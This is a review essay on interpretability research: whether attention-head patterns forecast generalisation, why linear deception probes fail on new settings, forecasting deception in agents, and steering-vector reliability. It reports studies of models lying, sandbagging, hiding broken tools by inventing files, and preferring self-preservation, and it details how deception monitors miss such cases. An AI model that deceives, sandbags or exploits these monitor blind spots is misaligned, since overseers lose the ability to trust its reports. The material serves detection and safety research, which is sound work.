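The test also doesn't justify the head's name, "Main Auxiliary-Detecting". In familiar sentences the main auxiliary is always the first auxiliary, so a head that simply attended to the first auxiliary would pass too. The translation neuron that might respond to doctors or to men is ambiguous in the same way. The head correlates with the hierarchical rule across models, but familiar sentences can't show that it represents clause structure.

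### Removing the pattern

To test whether the bracket models use these patterns, Li and colleagues forced every head to attend equally to all earlier tokens and left the rest of the network unchanged. Models with violation-detecting heads then followed the nesting rule less, as expected if those heads help carry it out. Models with sign-matching heads followed it more, so those heads had been reducing nesting, even though both types are about equally strongly associated with the rule. From the ablation result alone, one would have expected models with sign-matching heads to nest less than others. Replacing each head's pattern with its average, or ablating one head at a time, had effects in the same directions.

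The reversal appears only when the researchers sort heads by their behaviour on the unfamiliar strings. When they sorted heads by behaviour on familiar strings, as they had for prediction, ablation tended to reduce nesting for both types. One likely reason is that a quarter of the heads that are sign-matching on familiar strings switch to favouring violations on unfamiliar ones. The heads sorted on unfamiliar strings do predict the rule, with 94 per cent of flagged models following it, but a developer could not have identified them beforehand. The experiment therefore shows that a pattern can accompany a rule while suppressing it, but not that the heads used for the forecast suppress the rule.

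In the question models, ablating the heads changed hierarchical behaviour by less than one percentage point on average and did not hurt performance on familiar sentences. These heads predict the rule but don't seem to help carry it out. Li and colleagues therefore call the bracket reversal "a proof of existence" and don't claim it is general.

The researchers have no firm explanation for why a suppressing head accompanies the rule. Weight decay tends to prune leftovers from early training, but it makes the sign-matching heads more common, so they are probably not leftovers. The researchers suggest that the heads are side effects of learning to nest, or that they malfunction on unfamiliar strings.

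Ablating the heads on familiar strings would have revealed little of this. It lowered accuracy by only 0.6 per cent on average, and across models its effects in and out of distribution correlated at just 0.24. A strong correlation was unlikely because accuracy on familiar strings hardly changed, but a developer who ablated the heads on ordinary test data would still conclude that they hardly matter. Li and colleagues suggest that backup circuits compensate on familiar inputs and become unreliable elsewhere.

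### A shortcut that ordinary tests miss

Eighteen models followed neither rule. On unfamiliar strings, they answered true if the first bracket was opening and false if it was closing, so they rejected about 55 per cent of the strings. All 18 had one layer and no weight decay, and they made up 60 per cent of the models with those settings.

The first-bracket shortcut alone would label all the true familiar strings correctly but only half of the false ones, for 75 per cent accuracy. These models scored at least 99 per cent, so they were also doing something else. Li and colleagues propose that the shortcut is a circuit left over from early training, which the model has learned to suppress on familiar strings but not on unfamiliar ones. In support, they found that many one-layer models that end up counting seem to use the first-bracket shortcut earlier in training.

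A simpler explanation, with no suppressed circuit, also fits. A model could apply one rule everywhere, answering true only when the counts match and the first bracket is an opening one. This rule classifies every training string correctly, because every true string meets both conditions and every false one has unequal counts. The unfamiliar strings all have equal counts, so the model's answers on them would depend only on the first bracket.

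On either account, testing on familiar strings could never expose the first bracket's influence. The head test couldn't either, because these models have no hierarchical heads, so the test can't distinguish them from counting models. The researchers found the shortcut by testing on unfamiliar strings. The training settings would have been the best advance warning.

### Predicting one answer and predicting one model

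The two studies predict different things, so this result need not contradict the evidence that causal variables predict best. Huang and colleagues scored predictions about individual answers from one network. The head test gives one result per network, so it cannot identify which strings a half-nesting model will get wrong.

The features also have to remain predictive under different changes. Huang and colleagues read theirs from activations on the unfamiliar input itself, which may disturb a feature that merely accompanies correct answers. Li and colleagues read their feature only from familiar strings, so unfamiliar strings cannot disturb it. Their forecast works only if training runs that produce the nesting rule also tend to produce the pattern. If the training run causes both, removing the pattern afterwards need not remove the rule. The forecast would fail if a different kind of training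 produced one without the other.

The two findings are therefore compatible. The bracket and question models are evidence against the general claim that only causal features can predict behaviour out of distribution, but Huang and colleagues' experiments did not establish that claim.

### Prediction without a mechanism

Li and colleagues defend their approach with an argument from the philosophy of science. Realists hold that the concepts in scientific theories, such as quarks, name real things. Instrumentalists hold that science aims to predict observations, whether or not its concepts name anything real. On this view, nesting structure is part of the researcher's theory of the network, and the theory is good enough if it predicts the network's answers.

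They add that interventions are less decisive than they seem, partly because an intervention can disturb more than its target. Their example is CRISPR gene editing, which can activate the tumour suppressor p53. Experimenters then unknowingly select cells with a defective p53 response, which distorts research on cancer genes. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues propose a similarly practical standard, judging an insight by whether it enables concrete decisions outside interpretability research.

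*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) sets a realist standard, requiring explanations to concern the network itself, refer to real entities, trace causes and be falsifiable. Its companion work, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), defines the causal condition as a continuous chain of steps from cause to phenomenon, which rules out a mere statistical correlation and would exclude the head test.

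Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) give the main causal reply in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. If activations at one layer predict refusal, they may cause it, or an earlier layer may hold some other concept that affects both the activations and the refusal. Observation alone cannot show which is true. The researchers also answer the pragmatic view that success on well-chosen test tasks is enough. They argue that such success supports a conclusion about new situations only if it rules out other internal explanations that would pass the same tests and fail later. They accept that a feature can be useful without describing what is really in the network, but they want researchers to say whether they have shown usefulness or an accurate description, and when the finding should transfer.

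Much of this reply doesn't weaken the head test, since Li and colleagues don't claim a mechanism and a common cause may be why their forecast works. The reply is stronger against using the test on a new population of models, because until researchers know why sign-matching heads accompany nesting, they can't say which change in training would produce one without the other.

Medical researchers face a similar choice when they want a prediction model to work in new hospitals. *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* (2024) describes one method that allows both causes and consequences of the outcome as predictors, and a stricter one that allows only causes. Both use causal knowledge to avoid predictors that vary between settings. The head in the question models predicts behaviour, but the stricter method would exclude it because removing it changes almost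 nothing.

*Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) takes the middle position that an interpretability claim should predict when a model will generalise, when it will fail, and which interventions would change that. The hierarchical heads predict generalisation and failure fairly well, but anyone who assumed that they all carry out the nesting rule would be wrong about which interventions would change the model's behaviour.

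### From toy models to larger ones

Li and colleagues knew both candidate rules in advance, trained hundreds of models, and could test each model on strings where the two rules give different answers. A developer with a single large model usually has none of these advantages. Li and colleagues also expect individual attention heads to matter less in larger networks, which would make a similar analysis harder.

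A regularity found in one population of models may not hold in another. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports on 61 models that researchers trained to have unusual behaviours, using seven training methods and two base architectures. The researchers tried to detect these behaviours with four techniques that read a model's internals. Success depended strongly on the training method, even among models that showed the behaviour equally often, and the ranking of training methods rarely carried over to another architecture or family of behaviours. The experiments measured detection of planted behaviours and did not test forecasts of an unknown rule, but they are a reason to recheck any link between internals and behaviour when the training changes.

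*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) proposes a competition to predict the behaviour of strong mathematical models. Entrants receive an olympiad-level problem, a model that has solved it, and a type of change to the problem. They must predict whether the model will still succeed or will fail on most of the altered versions. Since the answer can depend on both the model and the problem, the task combines the two kinds of prediction. In a trial on one model with eight billion weights, a classifier based on the model's confidence as it reasoned was right 69 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A probe on the last token of the input was right 58 per cent of the time, with a stated uncertainty of 7.5 points.

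## Probes for deception and why they fail in new settings

Researchers can label mathematical answers for a probe by checking them, but to train a deception probe they need examples of a model deceiving somebody. They mostly get these by instructing the model to deceive. The resulting probes separate honest from deceptive responses almost perfectly on data like the training data. On other kinds of deception, they often do little better than chance, and sometimes much worse.

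A probe could fail in a new setting because the activations there do not contain the information at all. Or they might contain it, but the probe has learned a direction that tracks something else. "Deception" might also be a name for several behaviours with no common representation, in which case no single probe could detect them all. Studies from 2026 mostly rule out missing information once the model has written its response. They are less able to show whether the probe learned the wrong direction or the behaviours have no common representation.

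### Building the probe

Much of this work starts from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, by Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025). Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the probe in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* and describe the method, which begins with simple factual statements, such as one about the blue whale being the largest mammal. Each statement appears twice, once after a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation) telling the model to pretend to be an honest person, and once after a system prompt telling it to pretend to be a deceptive one.

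The model does not write the statement itself. The researchers feed it in as the model's response, so the words are identical in both copies, and record the activations at each response token. They leave out the last five tokens, because a probe that saw the finished sentence could use its truth or falsehood instead of the model's reaction to the instructions. Logistic regression then finds the weights w and the offset b that best predict which prompt the model received:

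P(deceptive prompt | h) = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the activation vector, w is the probe's direction, and σ converts any number into a probability. To score a new response, the researchers average over its tokens.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the probe in scenarios very different from statements about whales. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes one in which the model plays a trading bot that receives an inside tip, which company policy forbids it to use. If the model trades on the tip, its boss asks whether it had inside information, and the model can confess or lie. Another scenario involves sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on a safety evaluation. According to Natarajan and colleagues, the probe's AUROC was above 0.96 on test sets such as these.

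The same method did much worse when Natarajan and colleagues applied it to Gemma 2 9B, a smaller Google model. Across ten sets of responses, the probe with the original prompts averaged 0.689. It scored 0.984 on a game whose prompt tells the model to lie, but 0.518 on sandbagging and 0.374 on one part of MASK, a benchmark that pressures a model to contradict the answers it gives to neutral prompts.

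### Changing the style of the answers

In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) looked for the cause of such failures in four Gemma 3 models, with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion weights. The training set had 1,000 factual questions, each answered once under an honest system prompt and once under a prompt that asked for false answers. The probe read the activations at the last token of the answer. On held-out examples, it scored at least 0.998 in every model.

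Kumar then had the models answer in eight styles: pirate, Shakespearean, childlike, formal academic, slang, robotic, poetic and sarcastic. The average score fell to 0.652 in the smallest model, 0.759 in the 4B model, 0.609 in the 12B model and chance level (0.485) in the largest. Kumar attributes this to larger models following style instructions more faithfully, which overwrites whatever surface cues the probe had learned.

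Adding varied styles to the training data helped. Kumar trained new probes on the plain answers plus the pirate, formal, robotic and poetic ones, and tested them on the four styles they had not seen. The average score on those four styles was 0.979 for the 4B model and 0.983 for the 27B model.

The probes that scored 0.485 and 0.983 differed in layer as well as training data. The first read layer 27, while the second, trained on varied styles, read layer 34. At layer 34, a probe trained only on plain answers scored 0.921 on the same four unseen styles, so the varied training data added about 0.06 at that layer. The rest of the recovery seems to come from the change of layer. For childlike answers, the probe trained on plain answers scored 0.441 at layer 27 and 1.000 at layer 34. A developer with only plain answers would have had little reason to prefer either layer, because Kumar's 95 per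 cent interval for the best layer ran from the 9th to the 61st of 62.

Style training is still a useful remedy that takes few resources, and it helped nearly as much on unseen styles as on the styles used in training. Sarcasm remained the hardest style, with a score of 0.932 in the 27B model.

### What the probe may be reading instead

A probe that still works when the style changes may not be detecting deception. In 29 to 41 per cent of Kumar's "deceptive" examples, the model gave the correct answer despite the instruction to lie. The probe separated these examples from honest ones about as well as it separated real lies (AUROC 0.998 against 1.000 in the 27B model), whereas a probe that tracked false answers should have scored them lower. The probe therefore detects that the model is working under a deceptive prompt. It might be picking up an intention to deceive, as Kumar points out, or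 only a trace of the instruction. In either case, a user could not use the probe to identify which of the instructed answers were false.

That check only requires comparing the instruction with what the model did, and it is probably the most informative control in this literature. Changing the topic is a much weaker control. *Rift* (2026) reports a probe trained on lies about geography that perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. But the test used only 12 facts per subject on a very small model, and all the lies shared a template, which the probe may have recognised. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes under different settings and found that the choice of training facts explained only 2.5 per cent of the variation in performance, while the choice of system prompts explained 70.6 per cent. In Llama 3.3 70B, a larger model from Meta, system prompts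 explained 71.0 per cent. They conclude that the probes capture intent and not content, but one would expect the same pattern if each probe captured traces of its own instruction.

Role-play and fiction cause a different kind of error. Natarajan and colleagues found that the probe trained on the original prompts flagged many harmless pieces of fiction. In one MASK scenario, the model played a Boeing spokesperson, and an airline executive asked about software faults in the 737 MAX. The model answered truthfully, but the probe flagged the answer as deceptive. A probe whose training prompts described outright lying classified it correctly. The researchers suggest that the original probe responds to whether an answer suits the role, and that it flagged the truthful answer because a loyal spokesperson would have lied. To expose this error, a test set needs honest answers given in character as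 well as those from an ordinary assistant.

Natarajan and colleagues also trained seven control probes on prompts for unusual but non-deceptive behaviour, such as joking, role-playing or being ignorant. Across the test responses, the control probes' scores clustered separately from the deception probes' scores. This is some evidence that the deception probes do not simply respond to any odd instruction.

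Two other shortcuts look unlikely, at least in Kumar's data. A classifier that used only the words of the text scored between about 0.48 and 0.56, so vocabulary alone does not explain the probes' success. The model's uncertainty about the next token does not explain it either, because the AUROC fell by at most 0.004 when Kumar removed the part of the activations that entropy could account for.

### Whether the information is there

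Training a second probe on the new setting is a direct test for missing information. If that probe also fails, the activations may not contain anything a linear probe can use. Yoo and Skapars (2026) did this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*. They trained the first probe on role-play scenarios that involve deception, then tested it on sandbagging and on two versions of the insider-trading scenario, Confirm and Report. It scored 0.874 on Confirm, 0.706 on Report and 0.606 on sandbagging.

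They then found the principal components of the role-play activations, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along each one. They kept the top 100 and trained new probes on the target data within that space. These probes scored 0.936 and 0.950 on the two insider-trading sets and 0.869 on sandbagging. The space therefore contained the information needed to separate honest from deceptive responses in the other settings, even though it was chosen using only role-play data.

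Other models give the same picture. Natarajan and colleagues trained a probe on each of their ten test sets and got an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of them. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tested probes on four kinds of lie told by Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. Ordinary logistic probes averaged 0.47 when they had to transfer, and probes trained within each set averaged 0.93. (The comparison is not quite like for like, because the within-set probes read the model's activations after a follow-up question about whether it had just been deceptive.)

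These results make it hard to blame the probes' failures on missing information. But a probe trained on sandbagging examples can use anything that distinguishes the two groups of responses in that dataset, including accidental differences introduced when the researchers built it. A score of 0.95 therefore shows that the activations differ between the groups, but not that the difference is a representation of deception.

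### Evidence for a badly chosen direction

Some probes do worse than chance in a new setting, rating honest responses as more deceptive than deceptive ones. Kumar trained probes on three kinds of deception and tested each on the other two. The scores for the 27B model were as follows.

| Trained on | Tested on factual lies | Tested on role-play | Tested on MASK |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Factual lies | 1.00 | 0.460 | 0.147 |
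| Role-play | 0.774 | 1.00 | 0.222 |
| MASK | 0.402 | 0.502 | 1.00 |

The probe's AUROC of 0.147 on MASK is far below chance, and reversing its scores would give 0.853. The direction clearly picks up something that goes with honesty in MASK and with lying in the factual questions. Moustafa and colleagues found a slightly more extreme case, with logistic probes scoring 0.13 and 0.14 at two depths. In that test set, researchers ask the model whether it knows how to do something hazardous and count a false denial as deception, so the honest responses admit to dangerous knowledge. A probe that partly tracks whether a response is improper would score these admissions as more deceptive than the false denials, although nobody has checked that this is the reason.

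Kumar also tested whether the transfer failed because each probe read a layer that suited only its own training data. Retraining the probes at the target dataset's best layer did not help on average in the 12B or 27B model. The exact figures are doubtful because the six transfer scores in the table average 0.418, while the layer analysis gives 0.602 for what should be the same test. Both are far below the scores of probes tested on the dataset they were trained on.

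Yoo and Skapars have the clearest evidence that role-play data could have produced a probe that transferred well, although ordinary training did not find it. They built a probe from the role-play components, each time adding the one that most improved the score on part of the target data. They used the target data only to choose components and fitted the weights on role-play examples. With 8 to 15 components, the probe scored 0.929 on Report (up from 0.706) and 0.832 on sandbagging (up from 0.606), close to probes trained on the targets. Taking the same number of components with the most variance worked only on Confirm, the easy target.

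Because the search used labelled target data, a developer facing an unknown kind of deception could not repeat it. Yoo and Skapars therefore tried to choose the components without any target data. Keeping the components that the original probe weighted most heavily worked no better than keeping them all, which suggests that the probe relied on cues specific to role-play. They had more success using a language model, which read the eight examples at each end of every component, described the contrast, and rated how well it should carry over to other settings. A probe limited to the 19 components with the highest rating scored 0.881 on Report, but only 0.662 on sandbagging. The researchers did not ablate the components to check that they play the role described.

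Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, trained a probe, removed its direction from the activations, trained another on what was left, and repeated the process. They found between 20 and nearly 100 directions that encode deception, depending on the model. If many directions fit the training data, nothing in those data leads ordinary training to the one that will transfer. The refusal example had the same problem, because harmfulness and the word "poison" fitted the original prompts equally well.

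More flexible probes do not solve this. Moustafa and colleagues tried one that could use interactions between pairs of activations, and it averaged 0.42, below the plain logistic probe.

The failure of probes to transfer to new settings is much better evidence against a universal deception direction than Kumar's comparison of principal components. Kumar rejects the idea that deception lies along a single direction because a probe limited to the first principal component scored only 0.61 to 0.80, while one with five components scored at least 0.908. But a linear probe with five components still uses a single direction, a weighted sum of the five, so the result shows only that the direction of greatest variance is not the best one for detecting deception.

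### Evidence that deception is several things

Natarajan and colleagues argue that researchers should stop looking for a universal probe. They wrote pairs of honest and dishonest prompts for 16 types of deception, including bluffing, concealment, forgery, white lies and dishonesty under pressure, and trained a probe on each pair. The best single probe averaged 0.721 on the ten test sets, a small improvement on 0.689. Choosing the best of the 16 probes for each test set raised the average to 0.797. On the MASK questions where the original probe had scored 0.374, the probe for dishonesty under pressure scored 0.697.

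The figure of 0.797 is inflated because the researchers picked the best probe for each test set after seeing the results. To check this, they chose the best of the 16 probes on half of a test set, and it was also the best on the other half 45 per cent of the time, compared with about 6 per cent by chance. They also generated new scenarios for each of the 16 types of deception. The probe matched to the type beat the original probe for 12 types, but was among the top three for only 8.

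Matching the probe to the type of deception helps, but it closes only about a third of the gap between the original probe and probes trained on the test sets. The 16 types also seem to overlap. Scores from the probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies had an average correlation of 0.85, and hierarchical clustering sorted all 16 types into four groups.

Whether a model was instructed to lie may matter more than the type of lie. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct a scenario, a true fact and a question about that fact. In the instructed version, the system prompt told the model to be honest, to fabricate or to omit something. In the spontaneous version, the scenario gave it a reason to deceive but no instruction to do so, and another language model judged what it had done.

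A probe trained on spontaneous deception scored 0.999 on instructed deception. The best probe trained on instructed deception scored 0.918 on spontaneous deception, compared with 0.981 for a probe trained on spontaneous deception. The two kinds of deception evidently share something, since the cosine between their average directions (a measure of alignment that is 1 for identical directions and about 0.01 for random ones) was 0.519 for fabrication and 0.435 for omission. Luikham suggests that spontaneous deception leaves subtler traces, so a probe that can find them also finds more obvious ones. The noisier labels may also have stopped the probe from relying on quirks of one dataset.

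Transfer failed when Luikham also tested whether a probe could identify the type of deception. A probe trained to sort instructed responses into fabrication, omission and honesty recognised only 16 per cent of spontaneous fabrications and 39 per cent of spontaneous omissions, although it classified 99.5 per cent of honest responses correctly. Training on spontaneous examples raised the figures for fabrications and omissions to about 93 and 77 per cent. These results all come from one model, and most of the kinds of probe in this section learned from instructed examples.

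Problems with the labels could also make deception look more varied than it is. Smith and colleagues argue that many test sets contain responses that are not strategic deception, which they define as trying to create a false belief in order to achieve something. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may only be responding by reflex. In a MASK scenario about a guard at a secret facility, Gemini 2.5 Pro lied to the president but also described its own posture and facial expression, as if it were writing fiction. When the researchers told Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim, so it may have "believed" what it was saying.

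If half the test sets involve acting or mistaken belief, a probe for strategic deception should fail on that half. Smith and colleagues add that even cases of real deception need not share an internal mechanism. They expect the simpler, reflexive kinds to be implemented in separate ways.

I don't think the step-by-step search by Yoo and Skapars shows conclusively that probes fail because of a badly chosen direction, since they ran the search separately for each target. It selected only five components for more than one target. This is consistent with role-play data containing several useful directions, each good for detecting a different kind of deception. A better test would train one probe on many kinds of spontaneous deception and try it on a kind left out of its training data.

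### Predicting deception before it occurs

Nearly all the scores so far measure how well a probe detects deception in a response that is already complete or mostly complete. The most extreme example is *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), which records nine models doing everyday tasks with software tools, feeds the transcripts through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trains probes on that model's activations. Such a probe might help to audit a transcript, but it has no access to the activations of the model that wrote the transcript and cannot predict what that model will do.

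Predicting deception before the model responds is harder than detecting it in the response. In Luikham's experiment, probes for spontaneous deception scored 0.981 on the response but only 0.604 at the last token of the prompt. Here missing information does seem to explain the low score, at least for a linear probe at that token. The problem hardly arises with instructed deception, because the prompt contains the instruction to deceive.

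The model may simply not have settled on deception by then. Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, measured when four reasoning models became committed to it. Their five settings, including a card game, a car sale and a job negotiation, reward deception without asking for it. For each point in a model's written reasoning, they kept the text up to sentence k, sampled 50 continuations, and counted the share that ended in deception, p(k). The change caused by one sentence is then

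Δ(k) = p(k) − p(k − 1)

and they call an increase of more than 0.3 a commitment to deceive. Depending on the model, between 16 and 58 per cent of deceptive runs contained such a jump, and on average the first one came 57 to 67 per cent of the way through the reasoning. Before a late jump, there may be a limit on how well anything can predict the outcome. If half the continuations from some point end in deception, even a perfect reader of the model's state at that point could only guess how a particular run will end.

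Merrill and Srivastava also trained classifiers to recognise these moments in four settings and tested them in the fifth. They report that word cues transferred poorly, while features describing how attention shifts from one sentence to the next generalised. They also found that intervening on small sets of attention heads, under 10 per cent of the total, reduced commitment to deception in other settings. This is some of the better evidence for a mechanism shared between kinds of deception. However, the labels are open to Smith and colleagues' objection. A model guiding somebody through a maze is labelled deceptive whenever its advice is not on a shortest path, although small models also make honest mistakes.

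Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Before Agent Tells The Lie*, come closest to a usable forecast. They gave Qwen3-14B tasks it could not properly complete, for instance because a tool was broken or a file did not exist. The model could report the problem or hide it by guessing or inventing a file. For each run, they found the first step that revealed its choice and trained a detector only on activations from earlier steps. On 500 test runs, half of them deceptive, the detector scored 0.894. When they also removed the seven steps before the revealing step, a detector scored 0.904. Only long runs have that many earlier steps, so the two scores probably describe different sets of runs.

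When Li and colleagues applied their detectors from the start of each run, the average score rose from 0.512 after one step to 0.800 after ten. They did not train a detector specifically on the first step, so the low score there shows that the later pattern was absent, but something else might still have been predictive.

The test runs came from the same five types of task as the training runs, so the result is in distribution by this section's standards. Li and colleagues also report no comparison with predictions made from the transcript alone. After ten steps of failed searches and repeated attempts, another language model might predict a cover-up from the text, in which case the activations would add little.

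The detector flagged 216 of the 250 runs that went on to be deceptive, but also 48 of the 250 that did not. At these rates, if only 5 per cent of an agent's runs were deceptive, about four in five alarms would be false. Li and colleagues used the alarms to decide when to steer the model towards honesty. The steering turned 121 of the 216 flagged deceptive runs honest, but it also turned 13 of the 48 flagged honest runs deceptive.

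## Steering directions that work on some inputs and fail on others

The steering towards honesty described above also made some honest runs deceptive. Such reversals are common in steering experiments. On multiple-choice questions, a steering direction usually moves a model the intended way on average but the opposite way on roughly a third of inputs. This share is much smaller for some behaviours than for others, and the geometry of the activations partly predicts which behaviours have fewer reversals.

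### Computing a steering vector

Most of the evidence comes from a method called Contrastive Activation Addition. It starts from questions with two possible answers, only one of which shows the behaviour. For example, a question about short-sightedness offers $10 now or $100 after a week. Researchers feed the model the question twice, once with each answer filled in, and record the activations a at the answer letter. The steering vector is the mean difference over n questions:

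v = (1/n) Σ [a(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) − a(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻)]

Here xᵢ is a question, yᵢ⁺ is the answer that shows the behaviour, and yᵢ⁻ is the other answer. The same question appears with both answers, so subtracting one set of activations from the other should cancel the question's topic and leave whatever distinguishes the answers. The following invented example uses activations with only two entries.

| Invented pair | With the behaviour | Without it | Difference |
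| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (5, 2) | (2, 1) | (3, 1) |
| 2 | (4, 1) | (2, 2) | (2, −1) |
| 3 | (6, 3) | (2, 3) | (4, 0) |
| Mean | (5, 2) | (2, 2) | (3, 0) |

The steering vector is (3, 0). Adding it to an activation of (2, 2) gives (5, 2), the average for answers that show the behaviour.

Suppose the three differences for another behaviour are (3, 1), (−2, 1) and (2, −2). Their mean is (1, 0), which is shorter because the differences partly cancel. It also points the wrong way for the second pair, where the behaviour goes with a lower first entry. The mean alone does not show this disagreement.

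### Why steering counts as evidence

If steering along a direction changes a model's behaviour, the direction has a causal influence on that behaviour, at least in the setting tested. Researchers often also take successful steering as support for the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a model represents each basic concept as one direction in its activations, the same in every context. Such a direction would be a good candidate for a feature that drives behaviour consistently across situations.

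The linear representation hypothesis requires the same steering direction to work on all inputs. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* that success on familiar inputs supports only the weaker claim that a direction works near the examples that produced it. Almost any smooth relationship looks linear over a small enough range, so the direction may fail elsewhere.

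### How often steering goes the wrong way

Tan and colleagues tested steering vectors on 40 datasets, most of them about a model's personality and opinions, in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. They measured behaviour as

m = logit(y⁺) − logit(y⁻)

where a logit is the score that the network gives a possible next token before it converts the scores into probabilities. They added v at seven strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5 times its size, and defined steerability as the slope of m against strength. On several datasets, the slope was negative for almost half of the inputs.

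Part of the variation came from the answer format. Steering worked better when a particular letter, or "Yes" rather than "No", stood for the behaviour, and the favoured token differed between datasets. The researchers had balanced the letters and words in the data that produced the vectors, but this did not remove the problem.

In the master's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) tested whether better training prompts would help. The experiments used 36 datasets of the same kind and one model, Llama-2-7B-Chat. Braun computed vectors from seven types of prompt, which differed in whether they included a filled-in answer, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and five worked examples. Each vector came from 250 pairs, and Braun tested it on 500 other questions.

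All seven types raised m on average, and none was clearly better than the rest. Depending on the type, steering lowered m on 29 to 43 per cent of the test questions. A vector with no connection to the behaviour would presumably lower it on about half. Random sampling of answers can't explain these decreases, because m is calculated directly from the network's scores. But the percentages include very small decreases, and a decrease doesn't necessarily change the model's answer.

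The share of questions that steering moved the wrong way ranged from 3 to 50 per cent across datasets. In the six most steerable datasets, it was between 9.5 and 22.5 per cent, and m rose by 2.1 to 3.2 on average. In the six least steerable, it was about half, and the average effect was also negative for some prompt types.

Other steering methods may not be more dependable. *Steering off Course* (2025) tested three of them on up to 36 models from 14 families and found that their effectiveness varied substantially.

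### Predicting which behaviours can be steered

Steerability seems to depend more on the behaviour than on the model. Tan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.77 between how steerable their datasets were in Llama and in Qwen. Braun looked for the reason in the activations that produce the steering vector.

One of Braun's measurements is the average cosine between each pair's difference and v. It is 0.95 for the first invented behaviour above and 0.25 for the second. The other measures how far apart the two kinds of answer lie along the line of v, relative to their spread:

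d′ = |mean₊ − mean₋| / √((var₊ + var₋)/2)

Steering had larger average effects and fewer reversals when either measurement was higher. Part of the relationship with effect size may be automatic, because v is shorter when differences cancel, and adding a shorter v moves the activations less. The relationship with reversals is more convincing because length does not explain it as easily.

In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) repeated the analysis on six newer models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, using 38 datasets on personas, truthfulness and safety. They computed each vector and its geometry from half of a dataset and measured steerability on the other half. In addition to the average cosine, they used a signal-to-noise ratio, which is the squared length of v divided by the total variance within the two groups of activations.

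| Measurement | Correlation with steerability, range over six models | After controlling for dataset | After controlling for layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.69 to 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Average cosine with v | 0.63 to 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Ease of separating the groups in few random dimensions | 0.47 to 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Number of dimensions the differences occupy | 0.16 to 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.07 |

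Across all the models, the signal-to-noise ratio correlates with steerability at 0.76 and accounts for 58 per cent of its variance. A developer can therefore use it to identify vectors that will probably not work. However, it predicts steerability for a whole dataset at a given layer, and the test questions came from the same dataset as the training questions.

Researchers disagree about why some behaviours are hard to steer. The mean difference may be a poor estimate of a direction that does exist, or the behaviour may have no single direction. Bhattarai and Alhanai favour the first explanation. They generated artificial activations with a known true direction, and the signal-to-noise ratio correlated at 0.91 with how closely the mean difference matched that direction. But because these data always contain a true direction, the experiment can't show that every real behaviour has one.

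Braun favours the second explanation because changing the training prompts changed the vectors a lot but did not make them more reliable. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) likewise argues that steering should follow the curved surface on which activations lie rather than a straight line.

Even in hard-to-steer datasets, Braun found that other linear classifiers could find directions that separated the two kinds of answer almost completely. This is weak evidence for the first explanation, because Braun fitted the classifiers to 1,000 activations with 4,096 entries each and measured separation on those same activations. With more entries than examples, a linear classifier can nearly always separate two groups, whether or not the direction means anything.

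### Features that detect a behaviour and features that anticipate it

Steering vectors may also fail because researchers usually compute them from answers that already show the behaviour, whereas a reasoning model may settle on its answer over many sentences before giving it. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (Kortukov, Komorowski et al., 2026) distinguishes detection features, which respond to a behaviour in text already written, from prediction features, which indicate how likely the behaviour is later on.

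The study covered four open-weight reasoning models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, and six behaviours. Three were multiple-choice preferences for immediate rewards, wealth and self-preservation. The others were complying with harmful requests, obeying instructions planted in a text, and siding with a user who was in the wrong. Depending on the model and behaviour, 23 to 88 per cent of prompts produced the behaviour in some of ten attempts but not in others, so the prompt alone often did not determine what the model would do.

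The researchers sampled ten responses to each prompt and at least ten continuations after every sentence of the reasoning. They labelled each sentence with how often the behaviour followed in those continuations, as Merrill and Srivastava did for deception. They then trained a linear probe on 100 prompts to predict this frequency from the activations at the end of the sentence, and tested it on 100 other prompts.

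For 64 to 91 per cent of sentences, the probe correctly predicted whether the behaviour was more likely than not, and the figure was above 70 per cent in 20 of the 24 combinations of model and behaviour. Its estimated frequency was typically off by 0.2 to 0.3 on the multiple-choice questions and by 0.1 to 0.2 on the other tasks. Some of that error is unavoidable, because with ten completions and a true probability of one half, even a perfect predictor would miss the measured frequency by about 0.12 on average.

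Kortukov and colleagues also trained the same kind of probe only on activations from final answers. It predicted much less well early in the reasoning, improved towards the end, and matched the first probe on the final answers. They conclude that models represent past and future behaviour differently. The result also fits a simpler explanation, that probes trained on answers transfer badly to reasoning, much as deception probes transfer badly between settings. The explanation may not matter in practice, because a probe trained on finished answers gives poor early warning either way.

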